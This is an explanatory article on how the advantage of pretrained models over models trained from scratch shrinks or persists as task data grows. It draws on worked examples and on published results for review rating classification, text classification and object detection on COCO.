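# When More Training Data Erases the Advantage of Pretrained Models

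## What a pretrained model's edge is and how it is measured

Pretraining is the practice of training a machine-learning model on a large and varied body of data before adapting it to a particular task. Most well-known AI systems start this way. Developers of a language model, for instance, first train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text, and only later train it to answer questions or write code. Pretraining is attractive mainly because it reduces the need for task data, meaning examples from the task on which the model will be judged. The size of this reduction, and whether it still matters once a task has plenty of its own examples, varies a good deal from one field to another.

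An online shop, for example, might want software to flag complaints among its incoming messages. Its staff have labelled some old messages as complaints or not, and these labelled messages are the shop's task data. The shop could train a model from scratch, starting with random weights (the adjustable numbers that determine the model's output) and training on the labelled messages alone. It could instead fine-tune a pretrained model, which means continuing that model's training on the same messages. Or it could use a pretrained model zero-shot, which means describing the task in words and taking the model's answers without training it on any of the messages.

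A learning curve plots a model's error rate against n, the number of labelled examples. For a model that trains on these examples, the curve usually falls steeply and then flattens, because the first hundred examples help far more than another hundred after the first million. The curve for a model used zero-shot is a flat line, because the model doesn't train on any of the examples.

The pretraining edge is the vertical gap between two such curves at a stated n:

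edge(n) = error of the rival without that pretraining − error of the pretrained model

The break-even point is the smallest n at which the rival matches the pretrained model. Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, write it as

n* = min { n : error of the rival at n ≤ error of the pretrained model }

and if no n within the available data satisfies the condition, there is no break-even point to report. A measured n* is rougher than the formula suggests. Experimenters train at a handful of data sizes, so the true crossing can lie anywhere between the last size at which the rival lost and the first at which it won, and the curves sometimes cross back at a larger n. It is also possible to read the gap horizontally, as the number of extra examples the rival would need to draw level, which Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, call the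 effective data transferred.

### Catching up, crossing and a lasting edge

Some invented numbers make the possibilities easier to see. Nobody fitted the formulas below to data; they are purely illustrative. Suppose that the shop's from-scratch model has an error rate of

0.05 + 2/√n

The 0.05 is a floor, the error that would remain with unlimited data (some messages are ambiguous even to staff). The other term is the part that more data removes, and it halves each time n quadruples. Suppose further that pretraining acts exactly like 10,000 extra labelled messages, so that the fine-tuned model has an error rate of

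0.05 + 2/√(n + 10,000)

The table shows both, along with two variants of the pretrained model, one with a permanent handicap of 0.002 and one with a floor of 0.048 instead of 0.05.

| Labelled messages (n) | From scratch | Pretrained, head start only | Pretrained, with handicap | Pretrained, with lower floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.250 | 0.070 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| 10,000 | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.066 | 0.062 |
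| 1,000,000 | 0.0520 | 0.0520 | 0.0540 | 0.0500 |

If pretraining gives only a head start, the edge is 18 percentage points at 100 training messages, about 0.6 points at 10,000, and roughly a thousandth of a point at a million. The horizontal gap stays constant because pretraining is always equivalent to 10,000 extra messages, but that many extra messages barely help a model that already has a million. The from-scratch model never fully catches up, so n* does not exist, though no realistic experiment could detect this. The edge drops below 0.2 points at around n = 25,000, while an error rate near 6% measured on 10,000 test messages has a standard error of about 0.24 points. A team comparing its two models there could easily report a tie, although testing both on the same messages would reduce the noise somewhat.

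With the handicap, the from-scratch model eventually overtakes the pretrained one instead of only catching up. The pretrained model's error is now 0.052 + 2/√(n + 10,000), and the curves cross where 2/√n − 2/√(n + 10,000) = 0.002, near n = 25,000. Beyond that point the from-scratch model has the lower error, by 0.2 percentage points at a million messages. Such a handicap could arise if pretraining leaves the weights hard to adapt, an effect that Hernandez and colleagues named ossification.

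With a lower floor, the edge still shrinks at first as the head start loses its value, but it levels off at 0.2 points however many messages the shop labels. Pretraining can lower the floor by supplying knowledge that the task's own examples do not contain. Something like this seems to happen in chemistry. *Does Pretraining Teach Chemical Language Models Chemistry?* (2026) trained pretrained and randomly initialised versions of one model on growing samples of the same labelled molecules. Training from scratch was expected to catch up at some sample size, but no such size appeared. Where a gap existed, it was essentially stable across dataset sizes, which in the shop example would require a lower floor and hardly any head start. Image classification looks more like the head-start case. *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) found that pretraining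 gives fine-tuned classifiers strong advantages at small training sizes "that may disappear with enough data".

Published work gives some support for the shape of these curves. Hoiem and colleagues fit the errors of image classifiers with the form α + η·n^γ, a floor plus a power of n, and note that theory typically puts γ at −0.5, the value behind the square root above. Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) gives −1/2 and −1 as the typical exponents for models with a finite number of dimensions. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reports power laws for real networks in every domain it covers, but the exponents have to be measured by experiment, and at very small n the models do little better than guess. (The shop's formula also fails there, giving error rates above 100% for n = 4.) *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of the subject, calls the power law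 only a good candidate, because it has not been statistically tested against alternative shapes.

The long tail has a plausible explanation. According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), if a task consists of K equally common kinds of situation, the share still unmastered after D examples falls exponentially, as e^(−D/K). If a few kinds are common and many are rare, it falls as a power law. Customer messages surely fit the second case, with thousands about late parcels and a few complaints unlike any other. Whether the pretrained model's edge vanishes or lasts depends on the floor rather than the exponent, because under any falling power law a fixed head start of 10,000 examples becomes negligible once n is much larger than 10,000.

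### Three comparisons that look alike

The shop's break-even point depends on whether it fine-tunes the pretrained model. Used zero-shot, the head-start model has an error of 0.05 + 2/√10,000 = 0.070, which the from-scratch model matches at n = 10,000. If the shop fine-tunes the head-start model, there is no break-even point. Published results differ in this and other ways, and three kinds of comparison in particular get confused.

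To measure what pretraining contributes, experimenters train two copies of one architecture (the layout of a network's layers and connections) on the same task data, starting one from pretrained weights and the other from random weights. Because the copies share an architecture, it cannot explain a difference in their scores. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (Hassid, Adi and Schwartz, 2026) uses this design with Qwen-2.5, an openly available family of language models, at four sizes from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (in effect, weights). *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (2026) applies it to models of brain recordings at six data budgets, from 2% to 100% of the labelled data. It defines the average gain at each budget as the mean score after fine-tuning the pretrained models minus the mean score after training from scratch. This average can hide tasks on which pretraining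 hurts.

The training recipe can still distort the measured edge. Hoiem and colleagues trained one image network with four different optimisers, the procedures that adjust the weights. All four did about equally well with pretraining, but the choice mattered when training from scratch, where the worst optimiser also gave the least consistent results. A careless recipe therefore hurts the from-scratch copy more and inflates the edge. Another objection is that the from-scratch copy may be a model nobody would build in practice. For example, a shop with 5,000 labelled messages would not train a network of 7 billion parameters from random weights.

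That objection is a reason to compare the pretrained model with the best specialist of any design. Wang, Khabsa and Ma (2020), in *To Pretrain or Not to Pretrain*, compared RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, with a much smaller network of an older type that they trained from scratch. Jerome and Simon compare pretrained forecasting models with classical statistical methods and decision trees. This is the right comparison for someone choosing a tool, but it is a poor way to learn why one model wins, because the models differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining. A specialist can win just because its simple design happens to suit the task. Experimenters also can't be sure that the best specialist they tried is the best possible. A better one would break even with less training data, so a break-even point from this comparison is an upper limit.

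Testing a general model zero-shot against a small pretrained model tuned on the task shows what labelled examples are worth against a bigger model with broader training. It has almost no bearing on whether pretraining helps, because both models are pretrained. *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) compared small language models such as RoBERTa with prompted general models such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o mini on eight datasets. It found that the small models needed about 100 labels on average to break even, but the number varied widely. Against zero-shot prompting, they needed 30 to 40 labels on the four datasets with several categories, 350 on three of the two-category datasets, and 4,250 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

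Pecher and colleagues also computed a stricter break-even point, at which the small model's mean score minus one standard deviation exceeds the general model's mean plus one. By this standard, fine-tuning needed 6,000 labels on BoolQ, and across all the comparisons it typically needed two to three times as many labels as under the looser standard. Someone who trains only one model can't average over lucky and unlucky runs, so they should probably plan with the larger figures.

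General models have improved since then, and the break-even points have moved with them. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026 that returns a probability for each answer on a list the user supplies. DeBERTa, a small pretrained model, needed 100 to 250 labels to outperform Jev on hate speech and 2,500 to 5,000 on one set of user requests. On another set of requests, CLINC150, it did not clearly outperform Jev even with the full training set. Jev's task here was easier than full classification, since it chose among at most 22 options that always included the correct one. A larger tuned model, with 4 billion parameters, outperformed Jev with at most 2,500 labels on every dataset, though only marginally on CLINC150.

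In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the methods from 24 published papers with Jev, used zero-shot, on 46 test sets. Jev beat the paper's method or came within half a point of it on 12 test sets. These were all 8 of the test sets where the original method had not trained on the paper's own labels and 4 of the 38 where it had. Šuppa and Kopčan attribute the most common shortfall to rules that annotators followed but that are not evident from the label's name. In one dataset, for example, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups, and a model that takes the phrase literally misses many of them. Models can learn such rules from labelled examples, which is a good reason to expect tuned models to keep an advantage on idiosyncratic labels even as general models get stronger.

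The answer can reverse depending on which general model is used for comparison. In *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026), a tuned 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.812 at detecting anxiety in social media posts, above GPT-5.6-luna (0.806) but below Claude Sonnet 5 (0.846), both used zero-shot.

### Whether the cost of pretraining counts

All of these curves have task data on the horizontal axis, and so they treat pretraining as free. To put a price on it, researchers usually estimate training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, with a formula that appears in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) among many other places:

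training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token, as *ScAn-Bench* (2026) explains. Running a token through the network to get a prediction takes about 2 operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working backwards to find how each weight should change takes about 4. The formula is an approximation, and *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) notes that actual compute varies with the implementation.

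In the experiment by Hassid and colleagues, the pretrained model was Qwen-2.5, which had 18 trillion tokens of pretraining. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that took 6 × 7 billion × 18 trillion, or about 7.6 × 10^23, operations. Training on the task then took about 100 billion tokens, or 4.2 × 10^21 operations, for both the pretrained copy and the from-scratch copy. The pretrained copy's edge therefore took no extra compute if pretraining is treated as already done, but if pretraining is counted, that copy used about 181 times as much compute as the other.

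Which accounting is right depends on who is asking. Hernandez and colleagues argue that ignoring the cost makes sense for anyone who builds on an existing model, and the shop in the example is in exactly this position. An organisation deciding whether to pretrain a model of its own has to count the cost, but it can spread it over every later use. Buss, Day-Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Fast Calorimeter Shower Generation via Multi-Geometry Pre-training*, turn this into a second kind of break-even point, which counts uses instead of examples. If pretraining costs P, training from scratch for one use costs S, and fine-tuning for one use costs F, then pretraining becomes the cheaper route after

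N* = P / (S − F)

uses. Their models imitate the sprays of particles that a photon sets off inside a physics detector, and each new detector design needs its own model. Pretraining took 852 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). For a new detector, training from scratch on 100,000 simulated sprays took 304 GPU-hours, while fine-tuning on 1,000 sprays reached the same quality in 125. So N* = 852 / (304 − 125), or about five detectors.

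The figure becomes eleven if we count the computer time needed to simulate the training data instead of the time to train the models. Both figures assume that every further detector needs as much computer time as the single one Buss and colleagues measured, but a detector that resembles the pretraining data may need little or no fine-tuning. They also tried pretraining on a fortieth of the data. This took 45 GPU-hours and saved at least that much on the first detector, but it gave worse results than full pretraining when only 1,000 sprays were available for fine-tuning.

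## Classifying reviews with millions of labelled examples

Online reviews suit experiments with very large amounts of task data, because customers label millions of them for free by giving star ratings. In 2020, Wang and colleagues at Facebook AI used such reviews to test how much pretraining still helps when a task has plenty of labelled examples. They noted that pretraining had not always produced the best results in machine translation, where training data is abundant.

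Wang and colleagues trained models to predict a review's rating, from one to five stars, from its text. The three datasets contained 6.7 million Yelp reviews, 11.9 million Amazon reviews of sports and outdoor goods, and 18.6 million Amazon reviews of electronics. They set aside a tenth of each dataset for testing and trained on subsets ranging from 1% to 90% of the whole, so even the smallest Yelp subset had about 67,000 labelled reviews.

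The pretrained model was RoBERTa, a variant of the language model BERT. Both are transformers, networks that compute their representation of each token from all the other tokens in the text. RoBERTa's developers pretrained it by hiding some tokens in a large body of text and training it to predict them. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes, RoBERTa-Base with 86 million parameters and RoBERTa-Large with 304 million.

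The model trained from scratch was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a 1997 design that processes text one token at a time and updates a running summary as it goes. The larger version had four layers and 4.8 million parameters, excluding its embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token). Wang and colleagues also tried a hybrid, an LSTM that used RoBERTa's embeddings instead of random ones.

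The table shows the lead of RoBERTa-Large over the four-layer LSTM, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Share of the dataset used for training | Yelp | Sports | Electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.07 | 4.88 | 4.70 |
| 10% | 4.16 | 2.40 | 2.57 |
| 30% | 3.05 | 1.64 | 1.55 |
| 50% | 2.79 | 1.51 | 1.41 |
| 70% | 2.55 | 1.45 | 1.35 |
| 90% | 2.48 | 1.27 | 1.31 |

No LSTM trained entirely from scratch came within 1% of RoBERTa, although the abstract describes the gap as narrowing that far. The best was 1.07 points behind even the smaller RoBERTa-Base. The LSTMs that came within a point of RoBERTa-Large, on the two Amazon datasets, used RoBERTa's pretrained embeddings. So even with 16.7 million training reviews, LSTMs trained from scratch never matched RoBERTa. Noise in the test set can't explain the remaining gaps, because an accuracy near 78% measured on 669,000 Yelp reviews has a standard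 error of only about 0.05 points.

The gap looks much larger when measured by the number of labelled reviews used for training. RoBERTa-Large reached 76.43% accuracy on Yelp after fine-tuning on 67,000 reviews, and the LSTM reached 76.37% after training on 6 million. A company that already has the 6 million reviews might still choose the LSTM for its speed, since it took 28 milliseconds on a CPU, compared with 950 for RoBERTa-Large.

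Some of RoBERTa's lead may come from its size and architecture rather than its pretraining. Increasing the LSTM from two layers to four improved its Yelp result by 0.28 points with the most training data but did not improve it with the least, so a still larger LSTM might have closed more of the gap. Wang and colleagues did not train a copy of RoBERTa from random weights, which would have shown how much of the lead came from pretraining.

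### How much of the narrowing is a ceiling

No model could predict every rating correctly, because two customers can write nearly the same review when one gives four stars and the other gives five. In *Seeing stars*, Pang and Lee (2005) asked two people to judge which of two reviews was more positive. Both were always right when the ratings differed by at least one and a half stars, but made mistakes when the ratings were closer.

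Better language models do not remove this problem. Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026), in *The signal is the ceiling*, used GPT models to predict baseball fans' ratings of a game, from 0 to 10, based on their written comments. The best configuration came within one point of the true rating 69% of the time, and replacing GPT 4.1 with the newer GPT 5.2 lowered this to 67%. Hong and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to the models giving complaints too much weight, which a better prompt can reduce. They attribute the rest to information missing from the comments. For example, a fan might complain about the parking and still rate the day highly because of the game.

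A ceiling like this narrows the gap between models. Between the smallest and largest Yelp subsets, RoBERTa-Large gained 2.4 points and the LSTM gained 9.0. If RoBERTa-Large started close to the best achievable accuracy, it had little room to improve, so the gap had to shrink as the LSTM improved, regardless of how much pretraining helped.

RoBERTa-Large made 28% fewer errors than the LSTM with 67,000 Yelp reviews and about 10% fewer with 6 million. On the Amazon datasets, where the LSTM gets about 22% of ratings wrong, a one-point gap in accuracy would mean about 4.5% fewer errors for the better model. That is a small reduction, but all these percentages include errors that no model could avoid, so the reduction in avoidable errors would be larger.

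The curve from the previous section, a floor plus a power of n, gives a rough idea of how many errors are avoidable. Fitted to the published Yelp accuracies, it matches both models closely and gives a floor of about 19.5% error for RoBERTa-Large and 21.7% for the LSTM. Wang and colleagues did not make this calculation. If we count only errors above the 19.5% floor, RoBERTa-Large's advantage hardly narrowed, from 69% fewer errors than the LSTM with 67,000 reviews to 60% fewer with 6 million.

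I would not lean heavily on these figures, since treating RoBERTa-Large's own floor as the limit flatters RoBERTa-Large.

If the best possible model would still get 15% of ratings wrong, the shares become 51% and 29%. The other datasets are also less clear. The fitted floors for sports reviews are only 0.6 points apart, and for electronics RoBERTa-Large's errors had not begun to level off, so the curve gives no usable floor. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) reports that estimates of the ceiling for emotion labels also depended strongly on the method. Its firmest conclusion is that at least about 33% of the error on one emotion dataset is irreducible.

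Still, a simple head start does not fit the Yelp results. The LSTM gained half a point when its training data grew from 3.3 million reviews to 6 million, so another 6 million would probably add about another half point. If pretraining were worth a fixed 6 million reviews, RoBERTa-Large's final lead would be about half a point, not 2.5. The results look more like the lower-floor case, although RoBERTa's greater size could also have lowered the floor.

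### Pretraining on the task's own text

The LSTM's only training signal was each Yelp review's star rating out of five, which carries at most 2.3 bits of information. The review text offers much more to learn from. *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora* (Krishna, Garg and colleagues, 2022) takes advantage of this with a method called self-pretraining. The model starts from random weights, learns to reconstruct hidden tokens in the task's own training text, and is then fine-tuned on the same text with the labels. The method uses no broad data, so it amounts to a better way of training from scratch.

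Krishna and colleagues tested self-pretraining on ten classification datasets, ranging from 27 megabytes to 1.4 gigabytes of text. Their main model was ELECTRA-small, a transformer with 14 million parameters, whose standard pretrained version was trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books. Self-pretraining beat standard pretraining on seven of the ten datasets, and on average its improvement over random weights was 104% of that from standard pretraining. With the larger RoBERTa-Base, it did better on five of the ten.

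The largest dataset consisted of Amazon reviews labelled positive or negative. ELECTRA scored 93.86% from random weights, 96.13% with standard pretraining and 96.27% with self-pretraining. Because all three used the same architecture, this is a cleaner test than the one on Yelp. Even with 1.4 gigabytes of labelled reviews, standard pretraining eliminated 37% of the errors made by the model trained from random weights, so abundant labels alone did not make up for the lack of pretraining. Self-pretraining eliminated 39%, which shows that the advantage did not depend on text from outside the dataset.

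If outside knowledge doesn't explain the advantage, the training objective probably does. Filling in hidden tokens may teach patterns of language that a model learns only slowly from labels, or it may leave the weights in a state from which further training works well. Results on PAWS, which tests whether two sentences are paraphrases, favour the second explanation. ELECTRA scored 50% when trained from random weights, no better than chance, and 97.5% after self-pretraining on the same 139 megabytes of text. The data evidently contained the information needed for the task, but the model failed to learn it from the labels alone.

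The content of the pretraining text also mattered less than one might expect. When Krishna and colleagues pretrained models on one task's text and fine-tuned them on another's, the models got more than half the benefit of standard pretraining in 88% of cases.

Outside text did help on some harder tasks. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, ELECTRA scored 65.5% from random weights, 78.4% with self-pretraining and 82.3% with standard pretraining. On SWAG, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a description, the corresponding scores for RoBERTa-Base were 28%, 45% and 70%. SWAG's training text is only 22 megabytes, so the gap between the two kinds of pretraining may be due as much to a shortage of text as to the need for common sense. Krishna and colleagues also used models and a pretraining corpus that are small by current standards, and they accept that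 the zero-shot abilities of much larger models must involve knowledge from outside the task.

### What task labels add to a pretrained model

More recent experiments often compare small fine-tuned models with large general ones. Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, did this for relation extraction, in which a model identifies how two marked names in a sentence are related, such as person and employer. They fine-tuned five models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters and used GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 zero-shot. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of reported relations that are correct with the share of true relations that the model finds, and has a maximum of 1.

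On TACRED, a dataset with 68,000 training examples, the best of the tuned models scored 0.71 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.53. On SemEval-2010 Task 8, with 8,000 training examples, the tuned models reached 0.88 and the general models 0.70. Over seven datasets, a Qwen-2.5 model with only half a billion parameters averaged 0.83, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5.4.

The small models are pretrained too, so these results measure the value of task data, not of pretraining. The general models might have done better under other conditions, since their prompts listed the allowed labels without examples and GPT-5.4 ran at its default setting, without extended reasoning.

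Labels are still useful even with newer general models. Šuppa and Kopčan tried three alternatives to Jev, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, on test sets where unstated annotation rules seemed to be Jev's main problem. All three did worse than the original methods on every one of these sets. But with 500 training labels and a validation set, fine-tuning the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 closed a median of 97% of the gap between zero-shot Jev and the original methods. Smaller pretrained models such as RoBERTa closed 59% with the same labels, so better pretraining made each label more useful.

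Two other 2026 experiments varied the number of labels, but only up to about 15,000, so they can't update the Yelp result directly. Iqbal and colleagues included a word-frequency classifier with no pretraining. It needed 500 to 1,000 labels to outperform Jev on hate speech, and it never did so on financial sentiment, even with all 3,090 training examples. DeBERTa did so with 250 to 500. With the full training sets, DeBERTa outscored the word-frequency classifier on all five datasets by 3 to 18 F1 points on a 100-point scale.

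The amount of labelled data needed also depends on the kind of classification. In *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) trained a simple, non-pretrained classifier on news and tweets in African languages. For news topics, 400 labels were enough to reach 90% of its score with all the data. For tweet sentiment, it was still improving at the full training size in 11 of 12 languages. A plausible reason is that a few characteristic words often identify a topic, while sentiment depends more on how words combine.

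Small models fine-tuned on labelled examples do not always outperform larger models. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), GPT-5 with a few examples in its prompt scored 62.2 on sentiment in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, while the best fine-tuned small model scored 53.6. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) found that, on average across ten emotion datasets, zero-shot systems came close to models fine-tuned on the same kind of data. That comparison used only four broad emotions, so there was probably less to learn from task labels, and results on individual datasets differed widely, with each approach ahead on some.

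## Detecting objects in photographs with more labels and stronger augmentation

Object detection offers cleaner evidence than Wang and colleagues' review experiments because researchers have trained the same detectors from both pretrained and random weights, varying the amount of data and the training time.

An object detector takes a photograph and returns a list of boxes, each with a category (such as "dog" or "bicycle") and a confidence score. The standard benchmark is COCO, a collection of images of everyday scenes in which annotators marked objects from 80 categories. Its training set has about 118,000 images with roughly seven labelled objects each, and developers usually report scores on another 5,000 images.

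Object detectors are usually scored by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right category and overlaps a true box closely enough. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if two boxes measure 100 by 100 pixels and one lies 10 pixels to the right of the other, they share 9,000 pixels out of 11,000, an overlap of 0.82. For each category, the scoring program goes through the predicted boxes in order of the detector's confidence, highest first. At each step it computes precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of true objects found so far), and then it averages precision over all levels of recall. COCO's AP is the mean of these averages over all categories and ten overlap thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95. The box in the example would pass seven of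 the ten thresholds, so placing boxes more precisely can raise a detector's AP.

Until about 2018, developers usually built object detectors from a network trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. This network became the detector's backbone, the part that turns pixels into features. Developers then added randomly initialised layers to predict boxes around objects and label them, and trained the whole detector on COCO.

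### Training longer from random weights

He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, tested whether the ImageNet step was necessary. They trained Mask R-CNN, a widely used detector, from random weights with only two changes to the standard recipe. They trained for longer, and they used a normalisation method (a way of keeping signals inside the network in a stable range) that works when each processor can hold only a few large images. The table shows AP for two backbones, ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNet-101.

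| Passes through COCO | ResNet-50, random | ResNet-50, pretrained | ResNet-101, random | ResNet-101, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 36.8 | 40.3 | 38.2 | 41.8 |
| 36 | 39.5 | 40.8 | 41.0 | 42.3 |
| 48 | 40.6 | 40.9 | 41.8 | 42.3 |
| 60 | 40.7 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 41.9 |
| 72 | 41.3 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 42.2 |

Pretraining appears to add about 3.5 points after 24 passes, a typical schedule for fine-tuning, but adds nothing after 72 passes over the same amount of task data. A break-even point therefore means little unless both models have trained until more training stops helping. In earlier comparisons, the from-scratch model was often stopped too soon.

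The detector trained from scratch made 72 passes through COCO, three times as many as the pretrained detector, but the pretrained detector had already made about 100 passes through ImageNet. Because ImageNet training uses small images, the two processed similar numbers of pixels in total. By He and colleagues' figures, this was about 9.1 trillion from scratch and 9.4 trillion with pretraining. ImageNet pretraining thus saved time mainly for people who could download the weights. The balance can differ for other architectures. *You Only Look at One Sequence* (2021) found that ImageNet pretraining reduced total computation for its two smaller transformer detectors, even when the computation for pretraining was included.

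### Where catching up fails

He and colleagues repeated the comparison on random subsets of COCO, using ResNet-50. They tuned the training settings for the pretrained model and reused them for the model trained from scratch, which favours pretraining.

| COCO training images | AP from random weights | AP with ImageNet pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
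| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 118,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |

If we treat 25.9 and 26.0 as a tie, the break-even point lies between 3,500 and 10,000 images. Below that point, training longer did not help. With 1,000 images, the from-scratch model eventually fitted its training images as well as the pretrained one did but did much worse on new images. Tuning the settings for the from-scratch model raised its score only to 5.4.

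Pretraining seems to have been worth fewer extra images as task data grew. The pretrained model did slightly better with 1,000 images than the from-scratch model did with 3,500, so pretraining was worth at least 2,500 extra images at that size. If it had still been worth 2,500 at 10,000 images, interpolation suggests that the pretrained model would have led by nearly two points, but the measured lead was 0.1. The favourable settings probably exaggerate the value of pretraining at the small sizes, but they don't seem to account for the whole decline.

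Training from scratch also fell short on PASCAL VOC, an older detection dataset. It scored 77.6 on that dataset's own scale, compared with 82.7 for the pretrained model, and longer training did not close the gap. PASCAL VOC has 15,000 training images, more than the 10,000 that were enough on COCO, but they contain only 2.3 labelled objects each, or about 35,000 in total. That total falls between those of the COCO subsets with 3,500 images (about 25,000 objects) and 10,000 images (about 70,000), the range that contains COCO's break-even point. He and colleagues also suspect that PASCAL VOC's smaller number of categories, 20 instead of 80, had an effect.

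### Augmentation as a substitute for labels

Data augmentation means making extra training examples by altering existing ones. A mirrored photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and a program can calculate the new position of the box around it. Kaiming He and colleagues used only mirroring in most of their experiments, and they predicted that stronger augmentation would reduce the advantage of pretraining.

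In *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training*, Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues (2020) tested this by comparing four strengths of augmentation. The weakest mirrored images, rescaled them slightly and cropped them. The next added AutoAugment, a set of distortions such as rotations and colour changes. The third also rescaled images more widely, from half to double their size, and the strongest replaced AutoAugment with RandAugment, a similar method. They used a RetinaNet detector with a large backbone, EfficientNet-B7, and trained every version until its score on held-out images stopped improving. The table shows AP on the full COCO dataset, with a last column for self-training, an alternative to pretraining described below.

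| Augmentation | Random weights | ImageNet pretraining | Random weights and self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring and cropping | 39.2 | 39.5 | 40.9 |
| With AutoAugment | 41.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 |
| With AutoAugment and wide rescaling | 43.9 | 43.2 | 45.4 |
| With RandAugment and wide rescaling | 44.3 | 43.3 | 45.6 |

The pretrained model scored 0.3 points higher than the from-scratch model under the weakest augmentation and 1.0 lower under the strongest. It also scored lower at both intermediate strengths, and 0.7 lower with a different backbone, so the deficit is unlikely to be a fluke of one training run. The strongest augmentation added 5.1 points to the from-scratch model but only 3.8 to the pretrained one, probably in part because augmentation and pretraining both make up for a shortage of labels, so having one reduces the need for the other. But this overlap could only shrink the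 advantage of pretraining to zero. For the pretrained model to do worse, pretraining must also handicap it in some way, as in the shop example.

Zoph and colleagues also varied the amount of COCO data and the quality of the pretrained backbone. The standard backbone classified 84.5% of ImageNet test images correctly. A stronger one, which was also trained on 300 million unlabelled images, classified 86.9% correctly. All the results below use the strongest augmentation.

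| COCO training images | Random weights | Standard pretraining | Stronger pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 (20%) | 30.7 | 33.3 | 35.9 |
| 59,000 (50%) | 39.6 | 38.8 | 39.9 |
| 118,000 (100%) | 44.3 | 43.3 | 43.8 |

The break-even point lies between 24,000 and 59,000 images for the standard backbone and between 59,000 and 118,000 for the stronger one, so better pretraining raised the break-even point but did not eliminate it. Both ranges are well above the 3,500 to 10,000 images in the earlier experiments, even though stronger augmentation should favour the from-scratch model. The most likely reasons are that EfficientNet-B7 is harder to train on little data than ResNet-50 and that its pretrained weights are better, but the two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

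Augmentation can't replace pretraining when labels are very scarce. Zoph and colleagues also trained models to label every pixel of an image, using just 1,500 images from PASCAL VOC. The strongest augmentation raised the score without pretraining from 28.4 to 41.5 out of 100, but the score with ImageNet pretraining was 81.4.

Ghiasi, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation*, went further by cutting objects out of one photograph and pasting them at random into another. The results can look absurd, with giraffes next to footballers, but they work. With wide rescaling, a model trained on 75% of COCO with pasted objects scored about the same as one trained on all of it without them. On 10% of COCO, pasting added 4.8 points. The main cost is training time. Training from scratch took 576 passes with pasting and wide rescaling,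 compared with 96 passes with ordinary rescaling alone, so augmentation in effect uses computation to make up for missing labels. (Translation researchers have a comparable technique, back-translation, which creates artificial sentence pairs.)

### Self-training on the same photographs

ImageNet photographs can help a detector even when ImageNet pretraining hurts it. In the self-training method of Zoph and colleagues, a "teacher" detector first trains on COCO. It then draws boxes on the ImageNet photographs, ignoring their original labels, and the method keeps only the boxes with a confidence above 0.5. A "student" detector then trains on both collections at once, treating the teacher's boxes as if people had drawn them. Half of each training batch comes from COCO and half from ImageNet, and the student usually starts from the teacher's weights. This differs from the self-pretraining of Krishna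 and colleagues, which uses no teacher.

With all of COCO and the strongest augmentation, self-training raised the detector's score by 1.3 points, while pretraining on the same photographs lowered it by 1.0. With 20% of COCO, self-training raised the score by 3.4 points, and it added 2.7 points to a detector that was already pretrained, so it provides some benefit that pretraining does not.

Self-training probably works where pretraining fails because its extra photographs are labeled for detection, with boxes around objects in COCO's categories. Pretraining on ImageNet teaches the backbone to sort whole photographs into a different set of classes, and the detector then has to adapt. It is less clear how a student can surpass the teacher whose mistakes it copies. One plausible reason is that the confidence threshold removes many of those mistakes, while augmentation makes the student find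 the same objects in distorted images, a harder task than the teacher's.

Training on COCO and ImageNet together may also help. Using 20% of COCO, Zoph and colleagues trained one network from random weights to both detect COCO objects and classify ImageNet photographs. Joint training gained 2.9 points, slightly more than the 2.6 from pretraining, with 19 passes through ImageNet instead of 350. *Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) reports that joint training was also faster with SimCLR, which learns from unlabelled images. With 10% of COCO's labels, joint training reached 25.7 AP in 4.4 hours, while pretraining followed by fine-tuning took 16.8 hours to reach the same score.

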